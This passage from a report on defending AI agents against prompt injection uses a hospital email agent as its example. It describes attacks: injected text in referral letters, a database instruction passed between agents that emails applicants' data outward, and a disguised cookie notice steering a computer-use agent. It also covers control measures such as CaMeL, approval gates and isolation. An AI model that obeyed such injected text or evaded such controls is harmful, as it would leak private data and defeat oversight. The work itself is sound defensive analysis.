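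The attacker can still affect the content of the summary, so CaMeL tags each piece of data, and the hospital can write rules about which data may go where. A rule might bar anything derived from a patient's notes from leaving the hospital. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the two models protect against attacks on the sequence of actions, and the tags protect against attacks on the data that passes between them.

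Such rules can also block legitimate work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analysed a small agent that replies to a message using private notes. Without tags, an injection made the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the program then sent. With tags, the program blocked the reply, but it also did so when there was no attack, because any reply based on the notes counted as private. The hospital would have the same problem whenever a patient asked for her own test results. It would need an exception for patients requesting their own data and a reliable way to check who is asking.

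Tags cannot show that a summary is accurate. An injection in the referral letter could make the quarantined model leave out a penicillin allergy, and the program would send the incomplete summary to the ward as planned. Doctors who make decisions based on the summary therefore need to see the original letter too.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six ways of limiting an agent, including the approach CaMeL uses. All six follow one principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The hospital could use them as follows:

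| Pattern | How the hospital could use it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of ten approved replies and never sees the result | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any email | Changing course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers yes or no, and code counts the answers | Tasks that depend on comparing the full texts |
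| Dual model | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads it without tools | Plans that depend on the details of the text |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the patient's question before a model words the answer | Answers that respond to how the patient asked |

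The patterns differ in what an attacker can still do. With a fixed plan, a malicious email can't make the agent contact anyone outside the plan, but it can change what the agent writes to the person in the plan. With map-reduce, a malicious email can affect only the answer about itself. If the recruiter used map-reduce on the CVs, a dishonest applicant could improve their own score but not lower anyone else's.

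Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several design patterns. Their ten case studies are design exercises, so they do not show how often the patterns fail in use or how much useful work the patterns prevent.

### What later tests found

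*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with and without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the models' success rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower across all five and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write a program to handle each tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers had to describe the format of every output in advance to get reasonable results. They also left CaMeL's data rules switched off, so a hospital that switched them on might see a larger drop.

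In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks used in the test rather than the model's security, since attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model.

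All the attacks that still succeeded exploited a handover between agents. In one demonstration where every agent used CaMeL, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had put an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, as a parameterised query does. No attack succeeded after that, but the success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

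Other tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its data rules off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. Results depend heavily on how testers set CaMeL up, and a competitor has little reason to find the best settings. Still, in both papers' tests, the strongest protection came with a large loss of useful work.

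Separating planning from data doesn't protect an agent if its user asks it to treat the data as instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the agent wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said. A doctor who told the hospital's agent to do what an insurer's email asked would create the same weakness.

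Planning in advance also suits some tasks better than others. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on 60 tasks in which an agent had to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from outsiders. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a similar problem with long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to look at each result before deciding what to do next.

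Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another difficult case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it might meet. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for simpler tasks, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading unprotected ones. Attackers could not add actions, but they could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make the agent click through to a malicious site, because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

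### How well people catch dangerous actions

Requiring approval for irreversible actions helps only if the person reads the request and is willing to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

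The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding human review would have blocked only six more, for a total of 943.

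Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where none of their own files were at risk. A hospital clerk who knows the patients might catch more dangerous requests, but even at three times the testers' rate, clerks would miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, because the classifier also makes mistakes.

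Other research suggests why people approve so much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of interruptions. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer can miss an attack that hides stolen data in an email as invisible characters.

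The hospital should therefore ask for approval rarely. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, always allows others, and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much harm each action could do and whether it can be undone. The hospital's gate could block bulk exports of records, allow changes to appointments, and require a clerk's approval before sending a record to an outside address. If the clerk gets six of these requests a day, there is time to read each one.

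Tracking where data came from can also reduce the number of requests for human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents with such tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals while completing as many tasks. However, its claim that no attack can succeed assumes that reviewers stop every dangerous action sent to them, which Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to doubt.

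Clerks can judge a request better if it shows the patient's name, the recipient, whether the hospital has written to that address before, and a warning that nobody can recall the message, rather than just "Allow message?" Ordinary code should fill in these details, because an attacker may have influenced anything the model wrote. The hospital can also measure its clerks' attention by occasionally inserting a false request, as Anthropic's researchers did.

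### Controls from the Five Eyes agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but many of the technical controls they recommend would also help in a high-stakes setting. The agencies want organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse decisions ahead of efficiency.

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's autonomy gradually. For the first three months, the hospital's model could fill in forms while clerks made every change. If testing and daily use went well, the code could start moving appointments, and later send confirmations. Each increase in autonomy should depend on new evidence, and the hospital should reduce the agent's access after a failure. The agencies also say that agents must not be able to change their own permissions, and that people, not the agent, should decide which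 actions need approval.

A fail-safe default means the agent stops and asks a person when something is uncertain. If the phone system is down and the code can't confirm a cancellation, it should leave the appointment unchanged. But stopping is safe only if somebody notices. Urgent emails could sit unread all weekend in an unattended queue, so the hospital has to assign someone to check it.

Isolation limits how far an attacker can get. The computer that runs the reading model should have no connection to the patient records, and the agent should not be able to alter its own logs. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, so that an attacker who steals one can't use it for long.

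The hospital keeps earlier versions of the agent so that it can roll back to one that worked. It can also restore appointments from backups. But if a false message leads a patient to stop taking a drug, the hospital can't undo that decision, so it has to check messages about medication before they go out.

The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts start with the harm they want to prevent, such as a patient missing urgent treatment. They map who or what controls each step, then ask how the harm could result if an action were missing, wrong, too early or too late. Finally, they look for the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe action.

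In the hospital, this analysis would find dangers that a search for stolen data might miss. An attacker could send thousands of emails marked urgent, so that the nurse reached the real emergencies too late, even though every component was working as designed. The hospital could limit how many messages one sender can put in the urgent queue and give known patients a separate phone line.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why common methods for assessing hardware are unsuitable for AI systems. These methods rely on measured rates of random failure, such as how often a part wears out, whereas software fails because of how people designed it. Khlaaf recommends defining the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and assessing its hazards within those conditions. Without such limits,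 nobody could list all the situations that need testing. The hospital might limit its agent to short emails in English with no attachments, and send everything else to a clerk.

### Disclosing a flaw that has no patch

Even a well-designed hospital agent depends on the hospital hearing about new attacks. Traditionally, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier, the supplier writes a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details. In the meantime, customers are exposed without knowing it, but secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn of the flaw before the patch is ready.

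If no patch is possible, this arrangement sets no point at which the secrecy ends. The supplier knows about the danger, but the hospital, which could remove a tool or add a check, does not. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Lohn's introduction, argues in *Securing AI* that researchers should inform users and their security managers as well as suppliers. It also says disclosures should focus on limiting harm, and expects more responsibility for security to shift from suppliers to users.

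A useful notice to the hospital would say which combinations of tools are dangerous, which settings reduce the risk and what to look for in the logs. It would also help the hospital test its own system, because organisations often adapt models and an attack that works on one version may fail on another. CSET therefore asks researchers to put more effort into demonstrating attacks, since trying an attack may be the only way to find out whether a particular system is vulnerable.

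Publishing a working attack can also help criminals, as it may have done with the coding agent Cline. A reasonable compromise is to tell the public what an attacker could access and how to limit that access, and to give the exact wording of the attack only to organisations that need it for testing. This compromise is harder to carry out for a model with millions of users than for a product sold to 50 hospitals.

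It can also be unclear what to report. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) points out that sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, but people who wear them are not usually attacking anything. The report, based on a 2022 workshop of specialists, predicts that organisations will be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online if they can't fully patch them. It encourages organisations that use AI to share information about attacks. This would be valuable for hospitals, since an attack on one hospital's agent could work at every other hospital that bought the same product.

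### Whether strict limits remove the benefit

One objection to all these controls is that people buy agents to handle work nobody has planned in detail, so an agent confined to forms and fixed programs is hardly worth having. The tests of CaMeL partly support this objection. Strict separation can make an agent much less useful for long tasks that change direction.

The objection is weaker for the hospital. Suppose 300 of its 400 daily emails are appointment requests that fit the form. The restricted design then saves 25 of the 33 hours that clerks spend on email each day, minus the time they need for checks. An unrestricted agent could save at most about eight more hours, worth about £40,000 a year at £20 an hour for 250 working days. If a theft of patient records would cost £5 million, the unrestricted agent is worth the extra risk only if it raises the annual chance of such a theft by less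 than 0.8 percentage points, and nobody can currently show that the increase would be that small.

The calculation would change if the extra work were more valuable or the possible loss smaller. A software company might reasonably let an agent work freely on a copy of its code, on a computer that holds no passwords or customer data and can't publish anything. The agent can then change its plans as often as the task requires, and a programmer reviews the finished work. This limits what the agent can reach but not how it works, which suits tasks that CaMeL handles badly.

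Separation may also reduce performance less as models improve, since the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests lost the least. Some work will still be too open-ended for a restricted system and too dangerous for an unrestricted one, and people should keep doing it themselves.

### Deciding whether to deploy

Before deploying an agent, the hospital's managers should answer five questions in writing. The table compares the supplier's original design with the restricted one.

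| Question | One model with all three tools | Restricted design | Do not deploy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools? | Steal records or send dangerous medical advice | Disrupt appointments or delay an urgent reply | The organisation could not tolerate that outcome |
| Who would bear the loss? | Mainly patients | Patients and clerks | Nobody who represents those people can object |
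| Who accepts the risk? | Nobody has yet | The medical director, in writing, for six months | Nobody with the power to switch it off will sign |
| Can the hospital reverse the deployment? | It can switch off the agent but not recover stolen records | Yes, if it keeps enough clerks | The work can't continue without the agent |
| Have determined testers attacked the complete product? | Only the supplier has tested it | Yes, and they could not reach any records | Testers caused an outcome that the organisation can't tolerate |

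The first question takes priority because a low estimated chance of attack doesn't make an intolerable result acceptable. If the result would be unacceptable, the hospital can remove one of the agent's tools and ask the question again. If the agent would be useless without that tool, the hospital should not use the agent for this job.

The lapsed approvals at the Office of Personnel Management showed that the person who accepts the risk needs more than a formal role. The medical director therefore needs the authority to switch off the agent, and should not have a bonus that depends on launching it. If the director does not renew the approval after six months, the agent should stop automatically.

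Patients would bear most of the harm from a theft, but they don't choose the software. The hospital could tell patients that it uses an agent, offer them another way to get in touch, and let its patient-safety officer veto the deployment. It should also count patients' likely losses in full, including those it would never have to compensate. A manager who counts only the hospital's own costs would accept too much risk, as the firm in the earlier worked example did.

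To test reversibility, the hospital needs to find out whether it can do without the agent and which harms would be permanent. It can test the first by switching the agent off for a morning and having clerks handle the email, and the second by going through the agent's possible actions one by one. Something outside the model has to prevent the permanent harms, because switching off the agent afterwards would not undo them.

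An organisation that learns of a new flaw in an agent it already uses should ask the same questions. Musser and colleagues note that it may have to choose between taking a feature offline and leaving it running with extra protection. The hospital can make that choice in advance, for instance by agreeing to disable outgoing messages as soon as the agent sends one to the wrong person.

The approval should cover only the design the managers examined. If a department later asks for the agent to email test results because patients find the phone line slow, that is a new deployment, and the managers should answer all five questions again.
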